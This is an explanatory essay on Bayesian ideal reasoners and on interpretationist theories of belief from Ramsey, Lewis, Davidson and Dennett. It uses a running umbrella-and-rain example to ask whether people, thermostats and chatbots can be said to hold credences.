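# Bayesian ideal reasoners and the attribution of beliefs to minds and machines

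## What a Bayesian ideal reasoner is, and how it could apply to a mind

A Bayesian ideal reasoner is an imaginary agent commonly used in decision theory, statistics and economics. It has a definite degree of confidence in every proposition it considers, and these degrees obey the laws of probability. It revises them by one fixed rule when it learns something new, and it always chooses the action it expects to turn out best by its own standards. It is named after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on probability appeared in 1763. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesianism*, credits the modern version to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who worked independently in the 1920s and 1930s and treated probability as a measure of how strongly a particular person believes something.

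No human being is such an agent, but some philosophers think the ideal explains what it is to believe and to want. They propose that a system has beliefs and desires when the ideal fits it well enough, and that its beliefs and desires are the ones that make the fit best. If they are right, we have a method for deciding whether a dog, a thermostat or a chatbot believes anything. Judging the proposal requires some technical concepts, and one small decision can illustrate them all.

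### Credence, utility and a walk in the rain

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, which theorists usually write as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). It may be inaccurate. In Rescorla's example, a coin has a 30 percent chance of landing heads, but Mary thinks it is fair, so her credence in heads is 0.5.

Suppose Mary's credence that it will rain is 0.3. The probability axioms require all her credences to lie between 0 and 1, and her credence in anything true in every possible outcome to be 1. When two propositions cannot both be true, her credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of her credences in each. It will either rain or stay dry, and not both, so her credence that it will stay dry must be 0.7.

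Ramsey and de Finetti defended these rules with an argument about betting. Suppose Mary gives rain a probability of 0.3 and dry weather 0.8. She would think 30p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 80p a fair price for one that pays £1 if it stays dry. Anyone who sold her both would collect £1.10 and pay back £1, whatever the weather. Rescorla notes that some critics doubt that exposure to a sure loss is always irrational. The argument still illustrates what the axioms forbid.

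Now Mary checks the forecast. She thinks the local forecaster predicts rain before 70 percent of wet days and before 20 percent of dry ones. Her credence that it will rain and the forecaster predicts it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Her credence that it will stay dry but the forecaster predicts rain is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. So her credence that the forecaster predicts rain is 0.21 + 0.14 = 0.35, and her credence in rain given that prediction is 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.6.

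The probability axioms constrain the reasoner's credences at any one time. Conditionalisation is a separate rule for how those credences should change. When she learns E, her new credence in H should equal her old credence in H given E. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.3, and her credence in rain given that the forecaster predicts it is 0.6. When she learns that the forecaster has predicted rain, her credence in rain should rise to 0.6. Someone could satisfy the axioms on both Monday and Tuesday and still have changed her credences in a way that nothing she learned would justify.

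Mary also needs utilities to turn her credences into a choice. These are numbers for how strongly she wants each outcome: 5 for staying dry but carrying an umbrella, 10 for staying dry with her hands free, and 0 for getting wet. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability given the act. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home had an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7 before the forecast, and has one of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 after it. The ideal reasoner maximises expected utility, so if Mary matched the ideal, she would have left the umbrella at home before the forecast and would take it now.

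The utilities and the final comparison of 5 with 4 come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, which also works the case with utilities of 4 for carrying the umbrella, 8 for a dry walk without it and 2 for a soaking. The three outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella now wins by 4.4 to 4, so utilities must represent more than a ranking. In the original version, the utility of carrying the umbrella is halfway between those of the worst and best outcomes, which means that Mary is indifferent between carrying it and tossing a fair coin for either a dry walk without it or a soaking. In the altered version, it is only a third of the way up, so she would prefer to gamble if her chance of a dry walk were better than one in three, and it is 0.4. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Doubling all the original utilities and adding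 3 makes the comparison 13 to 11, and Mary still carries the umbrella. Utility need not measure pleasure either, since Mary may want an outcome because it is fair, even if getting it makes her less happy.

Theorists disagree about which probabilities to use as weights when an act is evidence for something it cannot cause. Mary's umbrella neither affects the weather nor provides evidence about it, so the rival definitions agree in her case.

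### Working backwards from preferences

An interpreter has to run this calculation in reverse, inferring Mary's credences and utilities from her choices, because we can observe only her choices. Representation theorems made this look possible. Meacham and Weisberg give the typical form in *Rejecting Representationalism*. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, then there is a probability function and a utility function such that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Some of the axioms require consistency. Transitivity, for example, requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Others are needed mainly for the mathematics. Savage, for instance, needed events as improbable as one likes, which a long enough series of coin tosses would provide.

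Ramsey sketched the earliest such theorem in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He took as given a person's preferences among conditional prospects of the form "X if P, and Y if not". *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley 2004) reconstructs his method, which begins with a proposition the person does not care about for its own sake, such as that there is a dust storm on Mars. If she prefers sun to snow, but is indifferent between "sun if there is a storm, snow if not" and "snow if there is a storm, sun if not", her credence in the storm must be one half. The storm can then serve as a fair coin, and gambles on it fix the distances between her utilities, just as the coin toss fixed the place of the umbrella between a soaking and a free, dry walk. Her other credences follow from the utilities. If leaving the umbrella at home is worth 4 to Mary, on a scale where a soaking is 0 and a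 free, dry walk is 10, her credence in dry weather is (4 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.4. The scale's zero and unit cancel out of that fraction, so the credences are unique even though the utilities depend on the choice of scale.

Bradley stresses that Ramsey assumed from the start that people choose by expected utility. Ramsey wanted a way to measure belief, as one might measure length, and he conceded that the assumption "cannot be made adequate to all the facts". He also left his proof incomplete.

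The statistician Leonard Savage proved what is still the best-known full theorem in 1954. He started from preferences over acts, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to states of the world. He defined comparative belief by betting, so Mary finds rain likelier than dry weather if she would rather have a prize depend on rain. Preferences that satisfy his axioms determine exactly one probability function, along with utilities that are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. This strong result requires Mary to have preferences over every pairing of outcomes with states, however absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of an act that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains, and it is hard to see what she would have to do to perform it.

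Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher, wanted a theory without such acts. He made propositions the objects of both belief and desire, so that to prefer one proposition to another is, roughly, to prefer the news that it is true. That Mary takes her umbrella is itself a proposition, so she has both a credence in it and a utility for it. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding theorem in the 1960s. It requires no preferences over impossible acts, but it does not determine a unique set of credences. One interpreter might give Mary a credence of 0.6 in rain, and values of −2 for news of rain and 3 for news of dry weather. Another might give her a credence of 0.3 in rain and values of −7 and 3. Both sets of numbers yield the same order of preference over every proposition built from the weather and some coin tosses, so her preferences cannot settle whether she expects rain or a dry day.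 The philosopher James Joyce showed that the credences become unique if the interpreter is also told which propositions she finds more likely, but then the interpreter must know some of her beliefs from the start.

These theorems establish that an agent can be described as an expected utility maximiser. Even when the representation is unique, whether and when that description is true of the agent is a philosophical question that no theorem alone can answer. Meacham and Weisberg point out that one can also describe a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic. In *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, Elliott (2021) says that many people have taken the theorems to show that choices can fix beliefs and desires, and he thinks they were mistaken.

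### Norm, prediction and account of belief

Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish different uses of the same mathematics. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, separates normative, descriptive and interpretive uses. In one of her examples, a woman generally carries her umbrella when the reported chance of rain is at least half, but one day she leaves it at home even though she is almost certain that it will rain.

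For a theorist who treats the ideal as a norm, someone who forgets her umbrella has made a mistake, and the norm would stand even if everyone made the same mistake daily. For a psychologist or economist who wants to predict behaviour, the model should include the forgetting if people forget in some regular way, and expected utility should be replaced if it predicts badly. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky replaced it with prospect theory in 1979, after they found that people judge the same sum of money differently when it falls short of what they had been led to expect.

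An interpreter trying to work out what the woman believes and wants can best explain her usual conduct by supposing that she minds carrying an umbrella only moderately, compared with getting wet. On the day of the lapse, she still has that desire and still believes that rain is coming, but she fails to act on them. Interpretation can therefore tolerate some error. Buchak's interpreter looks for the coherent set of preferences closest to the actual ones and infers the beliefs and desires from that set. If no coherent set comes close, the interpreter has to conclude that the creature is not acting intentionally at all.

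Cognitive scientists also apply the ideal to parts of a mind. They have had considerable success with models in which the visual system combines the light reaching the retina with prior assumptions, such as that light usually comes from overhead. These models describe processes that the perceiver cannot introspect. A person's vision could follow Bayes' rule closely even if her political opinions do not, and evidence about either is weak evidence about the other.

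The claim about what belief consists in is bolder than any claim about measurement or prediction. A thermometer measures temperature, but having a temperature doesn't consist in what the thermometer reads. Similarly, one could use the ideal to estimate Mary's beliefs while holding that the beliefs themselves are something else, perhaps states of her brain. The philosophers Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett each defended versions of the bolder claim, that to have a belief just is to be a system that the right sort of interpretation would credit with it. Of these uses of the ideal, this is the one that bears on which things have minds.

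### A person, a thermostat and a chatbot

Mary plainly has beliefs, yet she departs from the Bayesian ideal all the time. If she tests positive for a disease that affects 2.5 percent of people, on a test with false positive and false negative rates of 5 percent each, she may well conclude that she probably has the disease, even though the probability is only about 33 percent.

The thermostat on Mary's wall turns on the heating whenever the room falls below 20 degrees. We could say that it wants the room at 20 degrees, believes the room is too cold, and acts accordingly. Within its small domain it fits the ideal better than Mary does, but hardly anyone would say it has an opinion, so closeness of fit cannot be the only test of whether something has beliefs. Perhaps it also matters how much behavior there is to explain, how much simpler the mechanical explanation is, or how the system works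 inside. Rescorla's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests one condition, that an agent can have a credence of 0.6 that a horse will win a race only if it can represent the possibility that the horse wins. A metal strip that bends with the temperature probably doesn't represent possibilities in any comparable sense.

The chatbot is the hard case. When asked about the walk, it puts the chance of rain at 60 percent and recommends the umbrella. When told that the forecast has changed, it gives a lower number and different advice. It runs on a language model, a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Software picks one of them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the network to predict enormous amounts of writing, then train it further to act as an assistant. The network's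 next-word probabilities are about text, so they are not credences about the weather, even though they are probabilities inside the machine. After "Tomorrow in Bergen it will", a model might give "rain" a probability of 0.35 and "be" a probability of 0.3, and the "be" could lead on to "wet" or to "sunny". The 0.35 depends on synonyms, style and what people tend to write about Bergen, as well as on the weather. In a fairy tale, the most likely next word may describe something that no one believes. The probabilities add up to 1 only because the last step of the computation rescales them. At most, the 0.35 is a credence about how a document continues. If the chatbot has a credence about rain, we should look for it in the chatbot's answers and advice across many wordings, or in the internal states that produce them.

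Debates about who or what has beliefs often turn into debates about consciousness. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, posted on a statistics blog in January 2026 by a contributor who signs as Jessica, makes fun of this habit. In it, a speaker tries to present a study of medical decisions by language models, and the audience objects to the word "beliefs", then to "subjective" and eventually to "states". One reader replied in earnest that "belief" implies "a sort of consciousness that computers do not have". But the definitions above don't involve experience. Ramsey had already noticed that people hold their firmest beliefs with practically no feeling, and he thought the difference between strong and weak beliefs lay in how far we should act on them. Mary still believes that Paris is in France during a dreamless sleep. A chatbot could in principle have beliefs about the rain without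 having any experience. It may still turn out that only conscious beings can have beliefs, but that would need a separate argument.

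## The interpretationist account of belief

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if ascribing them is part of the best rationalising interpretation of it. An interpretation rationalises a system when it makes the system's behaviour reasonable given what the system has had the chance to learn. Lewis, Davidson and Dennett all relied on a skill that everyone has. We know a good deal about what our neighbours think, without examining their brains, because we know roughly what they have seen and heard, we watch what they do, and we assume that they are sensible. Perhaps, then, the facts that would justify a perfectly informed interpreter in ascribing a belief also make the ascription true.

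### Karl and the physical facts

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the mass and charge of each of his particles, his entire physical history, and what he would have done had things gone differently. She knows nothing else about him in particular, and must work out from these facts what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Philosophers call this task radical interpretation.

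Lewis's all-knowing interpreter is a device for asking how some facts settle others, not a method that he recommended or that anyone could carry out. If Karl believes that it is raining, something about the physical world makes that so, and Lewis wanted to know what does and by what principles. He assumed that two Karls who were physically identical, histories included, could not differ in what they believed, wanted or meant. He called this a minimal materialism, because the mental facts could depend on the physical ones even if no one could state them in the language of physics.

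The principles come from a general theory of persons that we all hold, mostly without stating it. According to Lewis, this theory defines "belief" and "desire", so something counts as Karl's system of beliefs and desires only if it more or less conforms to the theory. We also use the theory to make the empirical claim that nearly every human being has such a system. Since we all share these words, we must also share the theory that defines them. Lewis therefore excluded specialist scientific findings from the theory, because he thought they would change what the words mean.

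### Charity, rationalisation and four principles about language

Lewis proposed six constraints on the interpreter, two of which mainly determine the beliefs and desires she attributes to her subject, Karl. Charity requires her to represent Karl as believing and wanting what he ought to believe and want. She has to judge this by her own standards, since she can hardly use standards she rejects. But Karl has led a different life, and his evidence may have misled him, so she should not simply give him her own opinions wherever the other constraints allow it, as a crude version of charity would require.

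Lewis therefore suggested a refinement in which the interpreter looks for a single inductive method (a way of getting from evidence to belief) that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly the beliefs she ascribes to him. Likewise, a single set of basic values should yield roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires when combined with his. The interpreter then ascribes to Karl the errors we would have made in his place. The match need only be rough because Karl's upbringing may differ from ours. He may never have learned, for example, to beware of hasty generalisation or to like raw eel.

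Charity relates Karl's attitudes to his evidence, and rationalisation relates them to his behaviour. The interpreter must ascribe credences and utilities to Karl on which what he does at a given moment has at least as high an expected utility as anything else he could do then. Lewis used "behaviour" to mean bodily movement, such as Karl's fingers following a certain path. Describing that movement as signing a cheque is already an interpretation.

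Mary's umbrella shows why the interpreter needs both constraints. After hearing a forecast of rain, Mary takes the umbrella. Given her original utilities, a credence of 0.6 in rain rationalises this, because carrying the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 4. But a credence of 0.3 would rationalise it just as well if carrying the umbrella were worth 8 to her, since leaving it would then be worth only 7. The interpreter cannot tell which interpretation is right from her movement alone. Charity favours the first, because the forecast would raise a reasonable person's credence to 0.6.

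The other four constraints involve language. Truthfulness links the meanings of Karl's sentences to his attitudes about using them. If "Ionlay!" is true when a lion is present, Karl should want to avoid shouting it when there is no lion, and should expect a lion when he hears it. Generativity requires the meanings to follow from finite and fairly simple rules. Under the manifestation principle, the sentences Karl is disposed to utter should normally express his beliefs. The triangle principle requires his beliefs to be the same whether we state them in his language or ours. Lewis preferred to determine Karl's beliefs and desires first, treating speech as one more kind of behaviour to rationalise, and then work out what Karl's sentences mean.

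### Decision theory as common sense

Lewis defended admitting expected utility while excluding specialist science on the grounds that decision theory, without its frills, is a systematic statement of what follows from platitudes about belief, desire and choice. One such platitude is that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. Another is that they will put up with more trouble to avoid a likely soaking than an unlikely one. The mathematics makes these platitudes exact. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* compares our grasp of them to our grasp of grammar, since people follow grammatical rules that they could not state and might find hard to understand in a textbook.

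Lewis combined this idea with functionalism, the view that an inner state is a belief or a pain because of its typical causes and effects. He later gave a simplified Bayesian version, which Elliott spells out. The interpreter assigns to a person's total state a probability function P, for her credences, and a utility function U. The pair fits the state only if two conditions hold for every piece of evidence E she might receive. Learning E must put her into a state to which the interpreter can assign P conditionalised on E and the same U. In that new state, she must do what has the highest expected utility according to those two functions.

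Suppose the interpreter assigns Mary her original utilities and a credence of 0.3 in rain before she checks the forecast. This assignment fits only if her present state would make her leave the umbrella at home, and if a forecast of rain would put her in a state that makes her take it. A forecast of dry weather would have to lower her credence to about 0.14, and so put her in a state that makes her leave the umbrella. She will hear only one of these forecasts, but what she would have done after the other still counts. Elliott illustrates this with a fear of clowns, which consists partly in a readiness to run from red noses and silly shoes, even if the circus never comes to town.

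The numbers in this account are labels. According to Elliott, Lewis compared them to the numbers on a temperature scale, which let us keep track of how temperatures are related but are not themselves in the air. In the same way, Mary can have a credence of 0.3 without having a 0.3 stored in her brain. Because quite different pairs of functions can fit the same causes and effects, Lewis also added presumptions against bizarre contents, such as a basic craving for a saucer of mud.

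No human being could store a probability for every possible state of the world, and Lewis did not think that anyone did. In his view, the theory that defines belief is a theory of near-enough rationality, and anyone who holds it expects people to make mistakes. Elliott uses this point against a common reading of Lewis, on which the correct interpretation makes Karl as rational as possible. If Karl reasons about medical tests as badly as most people do, the best interpretation will attribute those errors to him. Karl also does not need the preferences over absurd acts that Savage's theorem requires, because his evidence and the presumptions about content help his preferences to fix his credences.

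Lewis later thought he had gone wrong in 1974 by considering Karl alone. Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, explained the correction with a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In a working 58C, a certain hardware state is the state of having 6099241494 stored in register 17, because of what that state does in the machine. If a defect gave the same state abnormal effects in one calculator, we would still say that it had the number in its register, because that is what the state amounts to in calculators of that model. Similarly, Karl might believe himself a fool even though an interpreter who studied only Karl would never guess it, because he is in the inner state that plays the role of that belief in human beings generally.

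The Bayesian description therefore primarily describes the typical member of a kind. The interpreter finds the inner states that play approximately the right roles in most people most of the time, then checks which of those states Karl is in. As Lewis admitted, this makes Karl's beliefs depend to a limited extent on what causes what in other people. He thought this more credible than requiring every belief to play its normal role in every believer.

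### Davidson and the sentences a speaker prefers true

Language plays a much larger part in Davidson's version. In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) pointed out that experimenters who test decision theory usually ask people to choose between options described in words, and assume that their subjects understand those words as they do. But we generally find out exactly what someone wants or believes by interpreting what she says, so a theory of belief that assumes we already know what she means leaves much of the problem unsolved.

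A person's choices depend on both beliefs and desires, and Ramsey had found a way to separate the two. Assent to a sentence depends on both belief and meaning. Mary accepts "It is raining" partly because of what she thinks about the weather and partly because of what she takes the words to mean. Davidson wanted to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from evidence that did not require detailed knowledge of any of them. In an essay first published in 1980, he chose as his evidence one simple attitude, preferring one sentence to be true rather than another. An interpreter might be able to tell that a foreigner has such a preference, and what events cause it, without knowing what either sentence means.

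The interpreter begins with logic. All that matters about the propositions in Jeffrey's decision theory is how "and", "or" and "not" build complex ones out of simpler ones. Davidson put uninterpreted sentences in place of the propositions, so the interpreter has to discover which of the speaker's expressions do the work of those connectives. Jeffrey's central axiom gives her something to look for. Take two sentences that cannot both be true. Let p and q be the probabilities that the speaker gives them, not both zero, and let u and v stand for how much she wants each to be true. The desirability of the compound that joins them with "or" is then

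(pu + qv) / (p + q)

which is an average of u and v, weighted by the probabilities.

On the interpretation in which Mary has a credence of 0.6 in rain, and values of −2 for news of rain and 3 for news of dry weather, "It will rain or it will not" is worth 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 3 = 0, which lies between the values of its two parts. Whenever Mary is uncertain whether a sentence is true and cares about the answer, she ranks either the sentence or its negation above a trivial truth like this one, and the other below it. If she speaks an unknown language, a word is a good candidate for "not" when adding it to a sentence regularly moves the sentence to the other side of a fixed point in her preferences, and adding it twice puts the sentence back where it started.

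Once the interpreter has identified the connectives, Jeffrey's method gives her a credence and a desirability for every sentence, though these are unique only to the extent that Bolker's theorem allows. To find out what the simple sentences are about, she then observes which events make the speaker more confident of a sentence, and how the speaker's confidence in one sentence varies with confidence in others. Davidson considered a learner who says "That's a cow" in front of a bull. The learner may have mistaken the bull for a cow, or may use "cow" for both sexes. The interpreter cannot tell which from that sentence alone, but the learner's use of "That's an udder" may help. If the learner takes back "cow" on seeing that the animal has no udder, the mistake was probably about the animal.

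The principle of charity guides these choices. The interpreter must assume that the speaker is logically consistent, at least up to a point, and that the two of them agree more about what is in plain view than about what is hidden or inferred. Davidson held that she has no alternative, because if she supposed the speaker to be wrong about nearly everything, she would lose any reason to think that a given sentence was about cows rather than something else. He later argued that beliefs have content only if the believer also interacts with another creature. The causes of a belief about a lion include the lion, the light it reflects and the activity of the optic nerve. The lion stands out because it is the nearest cause that two creatures share when they react both to it and to each other.

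### The intentional stance

Dennett (1971) approached belief through prediction. *Intentional Systems* describes a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. She could take the physical stance and calculate the move from the state of the circuits and the laws of physics. She could take the design stance and follow the program, assuming that the machine runs it properly. Or she could take the intentional stance and ask what move would be best for a player who wants to win and knows the position. Dennett remarked that the best chess programs were already so complicated that even their designers could not predict their moves from the program, so the only practical way to avoid defeat was to treat the machine as an intelligent opponent.

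Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the strategy in steps. The interpreter treats the system as a rational agent and ascribes to it the beliefs it ought to have, which are mainly the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. The interpreter also ascribes the desires it ought to have, beginning in the human case with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and then predicts that it will act to satisfy those desires in the light of those beliefs. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, a drinker who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the next barstool still believes correctly that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake.

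The assumption of rationality makes the ascriptions useful. Suppose we ascribe to a mouse the belief that there is a cat on its left and cheese on its right. We have no reason to expect it to turn right unless we also assume that it will draw the obvious conclusion. Dennett therefore concluded that believing something consists in meeting two conditions. This strategy must yield many reliable predictions of the system's behaviour, and the most predictive interpretation of the system must include that belief.

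### The lectern, the thermostat and the chess computer

This criterion excludes objects whose behaviour we can predict just as well without attributing beliefs to them, so it is less generous than it looks. Dennett's example is the lectern he was speaking from. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with those attitudes would stay put, as the lectern does. But we already knew that the lectern would not move, and we chose the attitudes to fit. Attributing them lets us predict nothing new, so the lectern does not count as a believer.

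A thermostat does a little more. We can ascribe a few beliefs to it, but an engineer understands the mechanism completely and doesn't need them. It is also unclear why they should be beliefs about heat, since the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it differently. Dennett imagined improving it step by step, with an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do without reorganisation, and fewer ways to interpret its states. Dennett found no point in this series at which belief begins, though the difference between a thermostat and a person remains enormous. On his account, a thermostat can fit the Bayesian ideal more closely than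 Mary does and still be a poor example of a believer, because it has very little behaviour for the interpretation to predict.

The strategy helps us predict what a chess computer will do. A typical position allows many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, so assuming that the machine plays sensibly rules out most of the possibilities. In 1971 Dennett claimed only that we can predict the machine by ascribing beliefs to it, and that it made no difference whether we called them beliefs or "Intentional whatnots". By 1981 he held that anything whose behavior the strategy predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". He also stressed how narrow such a machine's rationality is, since it can only play chess.

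Robert Nozick, another philosopher, suggested as an objection that Martians of vast intelligence might predict everything we do from physics alone, as an engineer predicts a thermostat. If they had no use for the intentional stance, our beliefs might seem to exist only for observers with limited minds. Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. They could foresee every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares in General Motors, but they would miss a real pattern unless they also saw that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market.

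*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a more exact test of what makes a pattern real. Listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. A random scatter of dots allows no such saving. For Dennett, a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. A useful pattern can also leave out some of the data, as when we say that the picture shows bars with 25 percent noise. The lectern fails this test too, because adding beliefs and desires to "it stays where it is" only makes the description longer.

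Dennett's main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is on or off, and a simple rule determines its next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. Someone who can see every cell and applies the rule can predict the whole grid without error. In principle, the cells could be arranged to work as a computer that runs a chess program. To predict the program's next move, an observer could apply the rule to a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps, or she could work out White's best move. The second method may give the wrong answer, since the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but it requires far less calculation. It works only because of how the cells are organised, since this world contains nothing but the cells and their rule. Dennett thought that beliefs are real in the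 same way as the chess program's organisation.

### Inner causes, realism and rival interpretations

The three philosophers disagree most clearly about what must be going on inside a believer. Lewis took beliefs and desires to be real inner states that cause behaviour, and Elliott quotes him rejecting any analysis that replaces them with "mere patterns of dispositions". He left open whether the whole system divides into a separate state for each belief. Davidson agreed that beliefs and desires cause actions, and allowed that each mental event might also have a physical description. But he denied that strict laws connect mental and physical descriptions, so he did not expect to define a belief by the physical role of an inner state.

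Dennett placed the fewest requirements on a believer's internal workings. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that the orderliness of our beliefs must come from sentence-like structures in the brain, a "language of thought". In 1981 Dennett thought some version of this would probably turn out to be true, but he regarded it as a hypothesis about how believers work, not as part of what belief is. Ten years later he favoured a different explanation and used more dot pictures to support it. One program prints clean bars and then adds noise. Another scatters dots in loose clusters and repeatedly makes small groups of neighbouring dots take the colour of the majority, until edges appear. An observer can describe either result as bars without knowing which program produced it.

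This disagreement matters in the case of Karl the secret fool. Lewis could credit him with the belief because of the state he is in and the role that state plays in other people. Dennett could do so only if it helped to predict what Karl does.

Dennett ranked several philosophers by how real they took beliefs to be. He put Fodor first, then Davidson, then himself as a "mild" realist. Below him came Richard Rorty, who thought the pattern existed only for the observer, and Paul Churchland, who denied that there are beliefs at all. Lewis, who called himself a robust realist, belongs above Dennett on this scale. Dennett's view of self-deception shows how his realism was mild. When someone seems both to believe and to disbelieve something, he held, there may be no fact about exactly what that person believes, though it is an objective fact that the pattern has broken down.

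Davidson and Dennett also disagreed about what follows if two interpretations of the same person are equally good. Davidson saw no problem, and compared the case to recording a weight in grams or in ounces, where the numbers differ but the weight is the same. Dennett thought this comparison too reassuring. He imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Each predicts her behavior well over the years and dismisses the failures as noise. But their predictions fail on different occasions, and they may disagree about something as serious as whether she will take her own life. Dennett maintained that there might be no deeper fact about which of them had described her real beliefs.

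Lewis could accept much of this. Neither Brown's interpretation nor Jones's fits Ella perfectly, and Lewis granted that when no interpretation satisfies every constraint, several may be equally good compromises. He later suggested that we can then credit the person with the attitudes on which the best interpretations agree. But he refused to accept a tie between two conflicting interpretations that both fitted perfectly. If anyone proved that the known constraints allowed such a tie, he would take that as proof that some constraint was still missing.

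## The view that credences are defined by choices

Lewis's interpreter had to consider what Karl had seen, what he said and how other people work inside. On a narrower view, she needs only his preferences, because an agent's credences and utilities are defined as the ones under which its preferences maximise expected utility.

Lewis's interpreter could use the forecast to choose between two interpretations that explained Mary's umbrella equally well. Someone who defines credence by choice can't use the forecast, and has to ask what else Mary would choose until only one set of numbers fits. Meacham and Weisberg explain why this view has appealed to people. Preferences seem more scientifically respectable than beliefs, and a theorem about preferences would replace vague talk of confidence with something exact. It would also justify assigning numbers to a state of mind.

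### Measuring Mary's credence in rain

Ramsey's method of measurement shows how numerical utilities and credences could be derived from preferences, starting with utilities. Suppose the best prize on offer to Mary is a dinner, which we set at 100, and the worst is no prize, which we set at 0. The weather doesn't affect how much she would enjoy any of the prizes. The interpreter has already established that Mary has a credence of one half in a dust storm on Mars. If she is indifferent between a novel and the gamble "dinner if there is a storm, nothing if not", the novel has a utility of 50. If she is indifferent between a concert ticket and "dinner if there is a storm, the novel if not", the ticket has a utility of 75. A bottle of wine might be halfway between the novel and the ticket, at 62.5, and a box of chocolates halfway between the novel and the wine, at 56.25.

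The interpreter then offers a bet that pays the dinner if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. Mary prefers this bet to the chocolates but would rather have the wine, so her credence in rain is between 0.5625 and 0.625. Suppose she finds the bet exactly as good as a scarf, which further gambles have placed at 60. If c is her credence in rain, then

100c + 0(1 − c) = 60

and c is 0.6. A bet with different prizes provides a check. "Dinner if it rains, the novel if not" should be worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80 to her. If she valued it at only 70, it would imply a credence of (70 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.4, and no single credence would explain both answers. The method works only for people whose preferences are free of such conflicts.

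De Finetti used money, which is simpler, and identified credences with the prices at which a person would buy and sell bets. But if Mary's credence in rain is 0.6 and £45 is worth 60 percent as much to her as £100, she will exchange a £100 bet on rain for £45, and anyone who infers her credence from the price will get 0.45. Ramsey measured utilities first to avoid this mistake.

He needed the dust storm because he had to find a proposition with a credence of one half before he knew any utilities. His test was whether Mary minds which prize goes with which result. Suppose the interpreter tries it with rain, which Mary thinks is as likely as not, and uses a picnic and a cinema ticket as prizes. The cinema is worth 5 to her in any weather, while the picnic is worth 10 if it is dry and nothing if it is wet. "Picnic if it rains, cinema if not" is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and "cinema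 if it rains, picnic if not" is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5. She prefers the second, and an interpreter who overlooked the effect of rain on the picnic's value would conclude that she expects a dry day. A storm on Mars doesn't change the value of either prize, so if she doesn't mind swapping them, she must think the storm is as likely as not.

Ramsey called such propositions ethically neutral. Some people may have none, since almost anything might matter to somebody in combination with something else. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott proved a theorem that does not require them.

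### From measuring to defining

Whether Ramsey meant to define credence or only to measure it is open to dispute. He wrote that his proposal "amounts roughly to defining" a degree of belief by the odds at which a person would bet. But he also called the degree of a belief "a causal property of it", and proposed as a law of psychology that people act on mathematical expectation. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, takes the causal language seriously. He reads Ramsey as thinking that beliefs exist before preferences and help to produce them, so that, under suitable conditions, bets reveal how strong a belief is. Ramsey soon changed his mind about the psychology. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he treated the laws of probability as a condition of consistency on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

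Savage described his axioms as a highly idealised account of a rational person, and he knew that real people violate them and still have beliefs. The philosopher Patrick Maher came closest to a definition in 1993. He held that an attribution of credences and utilities to a person is correct when it is part of an interpretation that makes better sense of her preferences than any rival does. On his view, if all her preferences maximise expected utility for some credences and utilities, then those credences and utilities are hers, though she can also have credences when her preferences are less consistent. Maher's view is a form of interpretationism, but it starts from preferences alone, and he left open what else might count in favour of an interpretation.

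Elliott concludes that critics have often attacked a cruder view than these authors held, though he has no doubt that some people think credences are just preferences. The cruder view is still worth testing because it is the one on which we could work out what an agent believes from a representation theorem alone.

### An agent with opinions and no preferences

In 2007 the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek described a Zen monk who looks at a mountain and is confident that it is Everest and not K2. He is indifferent among all things, so he prefers no bet to any other. They argued that if we can coherently imagine him, then no account that defines credences in terms of preferences can be right.

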